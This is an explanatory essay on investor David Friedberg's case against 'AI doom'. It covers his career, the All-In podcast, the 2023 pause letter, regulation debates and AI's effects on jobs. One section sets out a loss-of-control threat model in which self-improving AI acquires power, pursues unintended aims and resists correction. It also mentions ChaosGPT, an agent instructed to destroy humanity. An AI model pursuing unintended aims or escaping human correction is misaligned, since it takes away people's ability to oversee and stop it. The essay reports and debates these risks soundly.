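# David Friedberg on AI progress and the case against AI doom

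## Who David Friedberg is and what the argument over AI doom is about

David Friedberg is an American technology entrepreneur and investor, born in South Africa in 1980. He runs a plant-breeding company and co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast on business, technology and politics. Since March 2026 he has also served on a council that advises the US president on science and technology. He expects artificial intelligence to make people richer and healthier, and he doubts forecasts that it will lead to catastrophe or mass unemployment.

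Those forecasts are called "AI doom". Strictly, the phrase means the prediction that advanced AI will probably kill humanity or permanently strip it of power over its own future, but people on *All-In* and elsewhere use it much more broadly. The argument became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. It flared up again in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from one of the leading AI companies and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

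### From weather insurance to seeds

Friedberg studied astrophysics at Berkeley, graduating in 2001, while working part-time in mathematical modelling at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. After a few years in investment banking and private equity, he joined Google in March 2004 as one of its first thousand employees and worked on acquisitions and on AdWords, its advertising platform. He got the idea for his first company from driving past a bicycle shop in San Francisco and noticing that business slumped whenever it rained. He co-founded WeatherBill in 2006 to sell insurance against bad weather to ski resorts, large event venues and farmers, and in 2010 the company decided to focus only on farming. He renamed it The Climate Corporation in 2011, and in October 2013 the seed company Monsanto announced that it was buying the firm for about $1.1 billion.

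In an April 2026 interview with Chris Williamson, host of the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, Friedberg described AI as the latest in a long line of tools that take in data, predict what will happen and let people engineer a different outcome (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). This is a natural view for someone who made a fortune from forecasting rain, and it makes AI seem more familiar.

Friedberg told Williamson that his "day job" is Ohalo, a company that his investment firm, The Production Board, set up in 2019. He has led it full-time since November 2023. He explained its method in *Armed with $100m in funding, Dave Friedberg unveils ‘boosted breeding’ tech*, an article in the trade publication AgFunderNews. When two plants reproduce normally, each passes on a random half of its genes, so a breeder who wants drought resistance from one parent and disease resistance from the other needs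 luck to get both. Ohalo uses proteins to switch off the halving, so the offspring inherit both genomes whole. Every seed from such a cross is genetically the same, which would let potato farmers sow seed instead of chopped-up potatoes. Friedberg claimed yield gains of 60% to 100% or more for some potato plants, and said many breeders he had met did not believe it.

AI helps choose the parents. A statistical model searches possibly millions of pairings and predicts the best two plants to cross. Notes to another interview, on the podcast site Fountain, list "genome language models" as one of its topics. These models learn from DNA roughly as ChatGPT learned from text.

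Ohalo, which had raised a little over $100 million according to AgFunderNews, gives Friedberg a direct financial stake in AI staying available and getting better. The Production Board gives him a less direct stake, because Alphabet, which owns the frontier lab Google DeepMind, helped finance it from the start and joined a $300 million funding round in 2021. Both are interests in using AI, or in keeping good relations with a company that sells it, and they are smaller than the interest of someone who runs a frontier lab. A rule about training the largest models would affect a potato breeder like Ohalo only through the price and quality of the tools available. Friedberg's old jobs at Google and The Climate Corporation do more to explain his outlook than to give him a financial stake.

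### *All-In* and the White House

Friedberg's two public roles give him a political stake. He hosts *All-In* with the investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Sacks. The show began in March 2020 and has more than a million subscribers on YouTube. Sacks took its way of thinking into government when he spent the first year of Donald Trump's second term as the White House's "AI czar". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, described the policy Sacks helped to build as moving fast, clearing away regulation, and treating China as the main threat, ahead of any catastrophe AI itself might cause.

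Basu describes one case in which the pressure changed a decision. In May 2026 the abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the White House enough that officials considered requiring a 90-day review of frontier models before their release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long for the industry and that China would use the time to catch up, and Trump weakened the plan.

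By then Sacks had left his White House post to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and Friedberg had joined it. The council's members are unpaid volunteers from outside the federal government. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that eight of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists, compared with one of the 13 members named on 25 March 2026, the physicist John Martinis. Nearly all the rest were current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Sacks announced that the council would recommend policies to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. A member who came to think the frontier labs should slow down would be at odds with that purpose and with the business interests of several colleagues.

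Friedberg's own influence on policy is harder to judge. Basu notes that he and Sacks, half of the show's core cast, are on the council, but credits the lobbying over the 90-day review to Sacks and the industry. Palihapitiya's name came up that September for a new post of AI czar, but Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, reported that Trump gave it to his director of national intelligence on 4 October. The hosts do not all agree. Calacanis often criticises Trump on other subjects, and in All-In's notes for its episode of 21 August 2026, Palihapitiya questions "the AI doom narrative" while Friedberg "addresses AI safety and transparency".

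The show's general position is still clear enough. By Basu's account, the hosts spent much of their first episode after the September resignation presenting the uproar as an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Huang interrupted an interview on stage at the *All-In* Summit to take a call from Trump, who told a delighted audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

### Three claims under one word

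Whether AI doom is a hoax depends on what "doom" means. AI researchers use "p(doom)" as a half-joking shorthand for the probability they put on an AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These estimates are only as clear as the event they refer to, and people commonly use "doom" for at least three different events.

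One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. At its worst, this is an existential risk, meaning one that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A second is misuse, in which the AI follows the orders of someone who wants to do harm, such as breaking into a power grid or making a pathogen. The most likely result is a catastrophe short of extinction, though an engineered pandemic might cause extinction. A third is mass job loss, in which AI works as intended and is used lawfully, but does paid work so cheaply that a great many people can no longer find any.

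People who warn about AI treat these as one as readily as people who dismiss the warnings. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay of nearly 20,000 words on the dangers of powerful AI. The Irish Times (2026) said it ranged from large-scale job losses to bioterrorism.

The mixture matters because answering one claim can leave the others unanswered. The history of earlier machines is evidence about jobs, but it has little bearing on whether engineers can control a system smarter than themselves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the control of a few large companies but also make the technology available to people who would misuse it.

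In the *Modern Wisdom* interview, Williamson asked Friedberg about "AI doomerism", which he described as the worry that power will gather in the hands of a few enormously rich people and that work will disappear. Friedberg answered that every technology spreads. He said people once feared that Cisco, whose switches ran the early internet, would control everything, and he sees the same happening with Nvidia and Google now that people can run capable models on a home computer. His answer is somewhat persuasive as a reply to the fear of monopoly, but it doesn't address loss of control, which Williamson had not raised in the question. If anything, a technology that spreads this fast is harder to recall when something goes wrong.

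### The argument about losing control

Loss of control is the claim that carries the talk of extinction, and so it deserves to be set out by someone who believes it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, is 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon announced his departure on X on Tuesday 8 September. The posts drew more than 110 million views. Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

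1. The leading companies are in a race to build superintelligence, AI that far outdoes people, and expect to get there by having AI improve itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Coxon's phrase for it, "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".
2. Such systems would have power in the world as well as knowledge. They will soon be able, Coxon wrote, to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources".
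3. The companies do not adequately understand how to keep systems like that under control, an accusation reported in Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026).
4. If they build one anyway, and it turns out to want something other than what its makers intended, people may have no means of stopping it, and everyone could die.

Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's claim about what the labs understand. He leads the team at Anthropic that works on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was right about what people at the company believe. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. That admission goes against the company's interest, so it counts for more than posts by someone leaving the company.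 Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes Coxon's report that the builders of AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This is weaker evidence because it shows only what some insiders think, and they can be wrong.

People who take the argument seriously still disagree about how fast AI will improve and how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them. The AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed both questions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published in November by Patel (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve so explosively that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both thought this difference was small compared with their agreement that the world needs a plan. Patel says today's models mostly seem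 "pretty nice", and the two researchers disagreed about how much anyone can infer from that about future models. Someone who finds today's good behaviour reassuring can accept everything Coxon wrote about power and poor understanding and still expect things to turn out well.

The probabilities in this argument are modest. Asked for a number, Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Someone who says that may still think survival is much more likely, and so may not believe in doom in the strict sense. To answer Hubinger, Friedberg would have to show that the chance of catastrophe is far below one in ten, or that the benefits of pressing ahead are worth a risk of that size. Showing only that catastrophe is improbable would not be enough.

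### What Friedberg expects instead

Friedberg expects very large benefits from AI. In the *Modern Wisdom* interview he was most excited about treating ageing, which he attributes to genes switching on and off in the wrong places as cells repair their DNA. He said treatments that reset these switches are already in clinical trials and expects them to spread over the next 10 to 20 years, though he allowed that results in animals may not carry over to people. He thinks the price of CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, will fall from millions of dollars to about $5,000. For energy, he hopes for nuclear fusion, because AI has begun to control the magnetic fields that hold the hot plasma in place. Electricity might then cost one cent a kilowatt-hour, compared with the 15 to 40 cents Americans now pay. (He also spoke of a hundredth of today's cost, which those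 figures do not support.) He conceded that the longest fusion runs still use more energy than they produce, and said of the timing only "Maybe it's a decade away, maybe not". Robots running on nearly free power would make food and housing cheap, and could build a mansion for "close to nothing". He said less about new materials, mentioning only the design of drug molecules and robot factories that would make metals and other substances from moon rock. Much of this depends on fusion, biology and robotics as well as AI, and Friedberg also saw "a risk of too much change too fast", perhaps enough to break the social order. Nearly everything on record about his view of AI, including these remarks, is unscripted speech, and much of it survives only in machine-made transcripts without speakers' names, so a single phrase is better evidence of the direction of his views than of their strength.

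## The March 2023 pause letter and the debate over regulating AI

The Future of Life Institute released the pause letter in the last days of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The signatories wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though work on GPT-4 and weaker systems could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the important companies, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The signatories also asked for lasting institutions, including a regulator dedicated to AI, official tracking of very large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

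The signatories called for a pause mainly because of competition between labs, which they said were racing to build systems that "no one — not even their creators — can understand, predict or reliably control". Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quoted this passage sympathetically. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come. The dangers they listed, several of which are now called "doom", ranged from machine-made propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people.

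Kahn (2023) reported an early count of over 1,100 signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Notes to *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast discussion from around the same time, put the total above 50,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Others had a business interest in seeing OpenAI slow down. Emad Mostaque ran a rival, Stability AI, and Elon Musk launched another, xAI, that July.

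Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed. Relatively few feared that AI would soon wipe out humanity. Many worried about how hard Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were competing, and many doubted that a six-month pause would happen at all. The long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that experts believed in doom in the strict sense, and refuting doom does not address most signatories' concerns.

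No frontier lab announced a pause, as the doubters had expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May that his company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he preferred audits and safety standards to a halt of fixed length. The US government came closest to the letter's requests in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

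### Episode 122: the letter on *All-In*

*All-In* discussed the letter almost immediately. The notes to its episode *Is AI the next great computing platform*, released on 31 March, link to the letter and list about 26 minutes on "reaching and containing AGI" and AI's effect on jobs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks. According to a machine-written summary from Summify (2023), the discussion covered systems that might improve themselves until they surpassed humans, and the fear of losing control that prompted the letter.

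Neither that summary nor a shorter one from All-In Podcast Summary (2023) includes an opinion from Friedberg on the letter. Both condense an 85-minute show into a page or two, so he may well have given one.

Friedberg's reported remarks are about work and don't show what he thought about containing AGI. Palihapitiya thought it unprecedented that a machine could replace human judgement in a closed system such as medical diagnosis. Sacks expected higher productivity and new opportunities. Friedberg, by All-In Podcast Summary's account, drew parallels with earlier changes in technology but accepted that AI could do things older technologies could not. That puts him somewhere between his two co-hosts on jobs.

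The hosts also discussed the RESTRICT Act, a bill aimed at the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and Friedberg was much blunter about this attempt to control software. Critics thought the bill would let the government monitor network traffic and punish Americans for using banned programs, and Friedberg expressed serious concern that it threatened the open internet. Someone with that worry is likely to be suspicious of a government licence for AI models too, whatever he thinks of the dangers of AI.

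### Episode 124: a drug regulator for AI

Two weeks later the hosts discussed AutoGPT, a free program that let GPT models write their own prompts and work through a list of tasks with little human help. Someone had already built ChaosGPT, a tongue-in-cheek version with instructions to destroy humanity. According to its notes, All-In Podcast's *AutoGPT's massive potential and risk, AI regulation, Bob Lee/SF update* (2023) spent 35 minutes on the question "How to regulate AI?"

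Palihapitiya wanted an agency to vet AI models before companies could sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new medicines in the United States. He pointed out that Americans already accept this kind of approval for medicines, securities and new forms of air travel. According to Summify (2023), the hosts also discussed how vetting might work. Specialists from OpenAI and another AI research lab could test a model together and agree on its quality, or the government could make Amazon, Google and Microsoft run unfamiliar models in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that prevents a program from doing damage outside it.

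He was the host most in favour of regulation, and he was worried about what people might do with fairly limited tools rather than about imminent superintelligence. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks the hosts' forecasts, quotes him in the same episode saying it would take "decades for agents to replace good judgment".

Sacks thought it was too soon to regulate AI. "We don't even know what to regulate," he said, according to All-In Podcast Summary (2023). In the same account, Friedberg objected that people anywhere in the world can develop software, so one country's regulator would struggle to control it. Summify groups the two men together as sceptics who also feared that America would hold itself back while other countries advanced, so it is uncertain how far Friedberg shared Sacks's argument about timing. Someone in the episode also argued that people can forge letters in Microsoft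 Word and fake accounts in Excel, and nobody blames the programs. That argument would suit Friedberg's outlook, but Summify does not attribute it to anyone.

A supporter of the letter could agree with Sacks that nobody knows what to regulate and see that as a reason to pause and find out before building something stronger. The FDA doesn't know in advance how a new drug will hurt people either, so it makes the manufacturer run trials and show the results, which puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, asked the Senate that May for a similar safety review before companies offered an AI system to a hundred million people.

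The comparison with medicines fails because it is unclear what an AI model should be tested for. A drug company names a disease and a dose, and the trial measures whether patients with that disease get better. People use a chatbot for almost anything, and in 2023 there was no agreed test that would show one to be safe. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against an agency that must approve or reject each model. It is much weaker against making labs report what they are training and let outsiders examine it, because both would help regulators learn what a later rule should cover.

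The worry about foreign rivals, which in practice meant China, is harder to answer. The signatories wanted a pause that covered all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, but they had no way to make a Chinese company join. Their best reply in 2023 was that American labs were far enough ahead to pause, and that the US had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China was also moving to regulate its own companies. On 11 April, three days before the episode came out, its internet regulator published draft rules that would require companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The rules had more to do with political content than with losing control of AI, but they undercut the idea that only Americans would face restrictions. These points support a six-month pause better than a long or repeated one, because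 a pause that outlasted America's lead could let China overtake it.

### Episode 129: licences, capture and small models

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee, as did Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Marcus (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (quoted in thezvi, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*). The hosts debated his testimony three days later. Palihapitiya again supported thoughtful oversight, Sacks called the proposal regulatory capture, and Friedberg said AI models were getting harder and harder to regulate because they were getting smaller and turning up everywhere (All-In Podcast Summary, *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big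 pharma bundling*, 2023).

Regulatory capture would work through the cost of compliance. Lawyers, tests and paperwork take up a small part of the budget of a company like OpenAI, but they might put a start-up out of business. A loose group of volunteers working on an open model may have nobody to apply for a licence. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, took up this argument at the *All-In* Summit that September. Fortune (2023) reported that he accused the leading companies of talking down open-source AI to government "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat".

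The evidence on motive is mixed. At the hearing, Altman said licensing should start above some threshold of computing power or capability, and that new rules should not stop small companies and open-source developers from innovating. That is the right design for avoiding capture, though a company can support a threshold in public and later lobby over its level. The big companies also had no single plan, since Montgomery, who spoke for another large established firm, did not want a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

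Altman's later conduct does him little credit but doesn't prove Sacks right. When he next testified to Congress, at a May 2025 hearing about beating China, he warned against rules that might leave American AI "slowed down", Fortune (2025) reported. He now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". If licensing had been a scheme to protect OpenAI's position, he abandoned it while OpenAI still had that position. The blogger thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had changed a lot in two years. The reversal is a reason to discount what Altman said in both years, but it has little bearing on whether licensing is a good idea and none on the pause letter, which he did not write and which would have hit his company first.

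Friedberg's argument about small models is more fundamental because it does not depend on anyone having bad motives. Once a capable model fits on a laptop, anyone can copy, alter and run it without permission. Summify (2023) records a comparison between inspecting such models and auditing every upgrade to Linux, the free operating system that programmers all over the world modify, but does not say who made the comparison.

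The best answer to Friedberg is that training a model is very different from running one. MosaicML, a start-up whose open model came up in the episode, had spent about $200,000 training it. Altman had said that spring that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A project of that size needs thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and only a handful of companies could attempt it in 2023. The signatories wanted to stop projects of that size, and a government could have found them. Friedberg's point is a good objection to requiring approval for every model, but it applies only partly to the letter.

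A licensing threshold set at GPT-4's level would become outdated, because methods improve and chips get cheaper, so each year a smaller project can match what only a giant one could do before. In time the rule would cover a great many ordinary developers, or the government would have to raise the threshold and exempt older models that had once been the most advanced. Supporters of licensing could hope to monitor the strongest systems while they were new, but they had no good way to recall them afterwards.

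The "nuclear" comparison in the episode's title has the same problem. Senator Josh Hawley had asked at the hearing whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and Altman mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a precedent for global oversight. Inspectors can look for a data centre much as they look for a uranium enrichment plant, but a trained model is a file that, unlike uranium, people can send by email.

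### How firmly Friedberg spoke in 2023

Friedberg's clearest position that spring was that AI would be hard to regulate. In the summaries of both April and May he stresses the difficulty, a milder claim than calling regulation impossible or wrong. One stronger remark from episode 129 may be his. In a passage published by All-In Predictions (2025), a host says there is no great or easy way for regulators to keep track of AI models, and "there certainly won't be in 5 or 10 years", once they run on people's own devices. The remark resembles the argument credited to Friedberg, but that does not establish who was speaking. The forecast is for 2028 to 2033, so it cannot be checked yet.

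Whether AI can be regulated is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Someone could believe that no government can control AI and be terrified for that reason. To conclude that there is little to fear, Friedberg also needed a reason to think the technology fairly safe. The only one credited to him in these three episodes is AI's likeness to earlier technologies. He made that comparison in a conversation about jobs, and he qualified it at the time.

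## Comparing fear of AI with earlier alarms

By 2026 Friedberg had developed his comparison of AI with earlier technologies into a fuller argument, which he used against fears of extinction as well as unemployment. In the April *Modern Wisdom* interview he said people are "programmed" to worry because their ancestors had to watch for predators, so every generation finds something that might wipe it out. His examples, according to The Singju Post's transcript, included the biblical flood, plague, starvation, climate change, COVID and now AI. He gave others around the end of August on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*: a 1963 *Newsweek* article about computers taking jobs, desktop computers, Photoshop, and the move from farms to factories.

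The argument is that people have many times predicted disasters that did not come. They would have predicted them whether or not the danger was real, because worrying is in their nature. The alarm about AI is therefore weak evidence of danger and will probably turn out like the others.

Several of Friedberg's own examples work badly as false alarms. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and COVID killed millions. Anyone who feared a catastrophe in those years was right, unless they expected extinction. Climate change is still going on, so nobody can call it a false alarm yet.

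Friedberg's starvation example weakens his case. He told Williamson that nineteenth-century farmers relied on guano, bird droppings shipped from islands off South America, and that people feared famine as the deposits shrank. By his own account, there was a "big call to action" before the Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. The best-known call was from the British chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that wheat would run short and urged chemists to find a way to capture nitrogen. Fritz Haber managed it about ten years later. Crookes was right about what would happen if nobody acted, and people who want more work on AI safety could cite him as a model.

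### What a record of survival can show

Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record an alarm that came true. If 1,000 planets each faced ten dangers, and each danger had a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 350 planets would survive all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Historians on those planets would look back on ten alarms that didn't come true, and so would historians on planets where the same ten alarms were groundless. None of them could tell from the record alone whether the dangers on their planet had been real.

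A defender of Friedberg could reply that most survivors live on the safe planets. Of the 1,350 planets with anyone left, 1,000 were never in danger, so a survivor who started with no idea which kind they lived on should be about 74% confident that theirs is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is legitimate, since nobody could have found themselves on a dead planet. Even if it is, there is still a 26% chance that the next alarm carries a 10% risk, which makes the overall risk about 2.6%. That is well below Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, but it is still a frightening chance of human extinction, and the estimate holds only if AI is the same sort of danger as the other ten.

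The best defence considers disasters that some people would have survived to record. If humanity had often come close to extinction, recorded history should include events that killed most people on Earth, but it includes none. This is good evidence about natural dangers such as plague, which people have always faced, but much weaker evidence about a new technology. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and their history includes near-disasters. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide that the report was false. Friedberg has argued that nuclear deterrence made the twentieth century more peaceful. That may be true, but deterrence has existed for only about eighty years, and the world was very lucky at times during that period.

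Past alarms can also be evidence about the people who raise them. If someone announces the end of the world in every generation, one more announcement is little evidence that it is coming. Friedberg is right about that, and it is a reason to discount a frightened public mood. But it does not answer a particular argument, such as Coxon's about losing control, which could be sound however many earlier predictions were wrong. Nor does the point about predators favour ignoring alarms. An ancestor who ran from every rustle in the grass was usually wrong about the danger but still did well to run, because running took little effort and a lion could kill him.

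### Sixty years of warnings about work

The history of failed predictions is much better evidence about jobs than about extinction, because people would survive mass unemployment and could record it. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears of technology, has examples of fears about jobs from every decade since the 1920s. John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" during the Great Depression. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that such fears had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless". A collection like this will favour fears that look foolish now, but it would be hard to compile an equally long list of times when machines caused lasting mass unemployment.

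Friedberg seems to have confused *Newsweek* with *Life*. *Newsweek*'s cover story "The Challenge of Automation" ran in January 1965, according to GilPress (2017), in *The Challenge of Automation, 1965*. The 1963 alarm came from *Life*, which published a piece on self-regulating machines that July, according to an editorial reproduced by CESJ (2012). One *Life* cover from about that time read "Automation's really here; jobs go scarce". Americans gained 21 million jobs over the following decade, by the count in RealClearMarkets' *Fear Not the Coming of the Robots* (2014). The slip does not weaken Friedberg's argument, because either magazine would support it.

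*Newsweek* got some of the details right. It reported that automatic lifts had replaced 5,000 lift operators in New York City since 1960, and it predicted that people would shop and bank from home by computer. It was wrong to suggest that a time when "the livin' is easy" might follow. *Time*'s "The Cybernated Generation", published that April, reported that the most radical forecasters thought as little as 2% of the workforce might one day have jobs. The same article acknowledged that total unemployment had hardly changed.

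The forecasters of the 1960s were wrong partly because computers had not yet done much. The Detroit Free Press reported in February 1965 that output per hour had grown by 3.6% a year since 1960, compared with 3.1% a year between 1947 and 1960. Unemployment was below 5%, and the economy had added 1.5 million jobs in a year. An economy can easily absorb an increase of half a percentage point in productivity growth. The calm of the 1960s is therefore weak evidence of what happens if machines improve very quickly, as people who worry about AI expect them to.

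The move off farms was a much larger change. Friedberg's figures vary. He told Williamson that about 80% of Americans worked on farms at the turn of the century and that fewer than 1% do now. A year earlier, on *All-In*, he had said 60% before the industrial revolution. The true share of workers in 1900 was about 40%, and 80% is closer to the figure for 1800. *Time*'s article put the farm share at half the population around 1895 and 7% by 1965. Friedberg is right that the share fell, and the country did not run out of work.

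But the fall from half to 7% took seventy years. Many farmers kept farming until they retired, and their children went to the factories and offices. Someone who loses an accounting job at 45 can't wait for the next generation to adapt. Calacanis pressed Friedberg on this in May 2025, during the jobs discussion on All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. The transcript numbers the speakers without naming them, but Calacanis addresses Friedberg by name just before the reply, "The velocity is greater, but the benefit will be faster." Friedberg added that if prices halve, someone who works 60 hours a week can keep the same standard of living on 30. That is true for someone who still has 30 hours of work, but a person with no job has no wage to buy the cheaper goods with.

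### The painter with five robots

On *The Diary of a CEO* Friedberg used the example of a house painter who gets five robots and can do five times the work. If a town has 100 painters, and cheaper painting leads people to order twice as much of it, the town needs as much work as 200 painters used to do. Since each painter can now do the work of five, 40 are enough, and the other 60 have to find something else to do.

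The number of painters needed changes in proportion to demand divided by output per painter. All 100 keep their jobs only if demand rises fivefold. Whether it does depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. If the robots are nearly free and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price drops by 80%. Demand then rises fivefold if elasticity is 1, but only doubles if it is about 0.43. Most people want their house painted every several years and would not want it done five times as often at any price. Software may be different, because people seem to want a great deal of it that nobody has been able to afford.

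Friedberg has a good point that the effects go beyond the 60 painters. Customers in the example now buy twice as much painting at a fifth of the price, so they spend only 40% of what they did before. They can spend the other 60% on restaurants, holidays or bicycles, and somebody has to provide those. He made the same point to Williamson about cars, which ruined the stables but led to mechanics, motels, petrol stations and new towns along the highways, a list nobody could have predicted in 1900.

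The money creates jobs for painters only if the new goods need people to make them. Williamson worried that AI is "a difference of kind, not just a difference of degree", and horses illustrate this concern. The stable hand could work at a motel because people could do things that cars could not, but the horse had no other work to move to. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Photoshop and desktop computers left plenty for people to do, since someone still had to decide what the picture or the letter was for. If AI and robots can also run the restaurant and build the bicycle, the customers' savings will go mostly to whoever owns the machines.

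Friedberg's answer is that everyone should own robots. He imagined one in a garage that orders parts, builds custom bicycles and posts them to customers, and he said the real question was which of the people folding T-shirts today would think to buy five robots and start a business. He expects open-weight models to help spread these gains. But he also says every technology becomes a cheap commodity, which would limit what owners can earn. The first painter to buy robots will do very well. Once every painter has them, competition will push the price of painting down towards the cost of running a robot, and owning them will bring little profit.

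He gave another version of the argument on *All-In*. Sacks, crediting the point to Satya Nadella of Microsoft, said AI could put 10% to 20% of knowledge workers out of a job only if it was powerful enough to produce extraordinary growth, perhaps 10% a year. Friedberg agreed and added, "That's more income for everyone." Sacks's point is persuasive, since it is hard to see how AI could do that much work without output rising sharply. Friedberg's conclusion does not follow, because an economy can grow by 10% while the gains go to people who own shares and data centres. Whether the growth reaches anybody else depends on wages, taxes and ownership.

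### Young workers and the Stanford study

Bartlett presented Friedberg with contrary evidence, a finding that employment had fallen by 13%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The finding comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. The three Stanford economists sorted occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared young workers in the most and least exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out. They also allowed for shocks to individual firms, so that a company cutting staff across the board would not distort the result.

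ADP Research put the actual drop in employment for this group at 6% between late 2022 and July 2025. The rest of the 13% relative fall comes from growth elsewhere. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

Palihapitiya had described the mechanism on *All-In* in May 2025, before the paper appeared. He said companies were hiring fewer graduates because experienced staff could now use AI for routine tasks. He thought this was good overall but saw a tough market for new graduates, and advised them to master the tools and join young companies or start their own.

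The 13% figure was probably out of date when Bartlett quoted it. The economists published a revision on 12 August 2026, which *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises. Young people's employment in highly exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, compared with 15% a year earlier. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people, with no comparable increase in departures. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with a task.

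The findings give both sides some support. The economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, and they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies and account for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, an objection raised in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026).

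Other researchers are divided. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Bharat Chandar, one of the three Stanford economists, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's Current Population Survey. That survey covers far fewer workers than ADP's records, so it could easily miss a change confined to people in their early twenties. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a Danish study in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a large survey of workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment. It also cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially of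 juniors. In research on freelancers that it cites, demand for writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

Friedberg's claim about the total number of jobs has held up so far. His claim that people will move to new work looks weaker for the young, because most people learn enough in their first job to get a second one. The Stanford economists found that experienced workers did best in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If firms stop hiring beginners, it is unclear where they will find experienced workers in 2040.

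### How sure Friedberg is about jobs

In May 2025 Friedberg called it "an almost certainty" that AI would bring more investment, growth and new jobs, and called the new jobs "an inevitability". When discussing driving with Calacanis, he conceded that some kinds of work would stop making sense.

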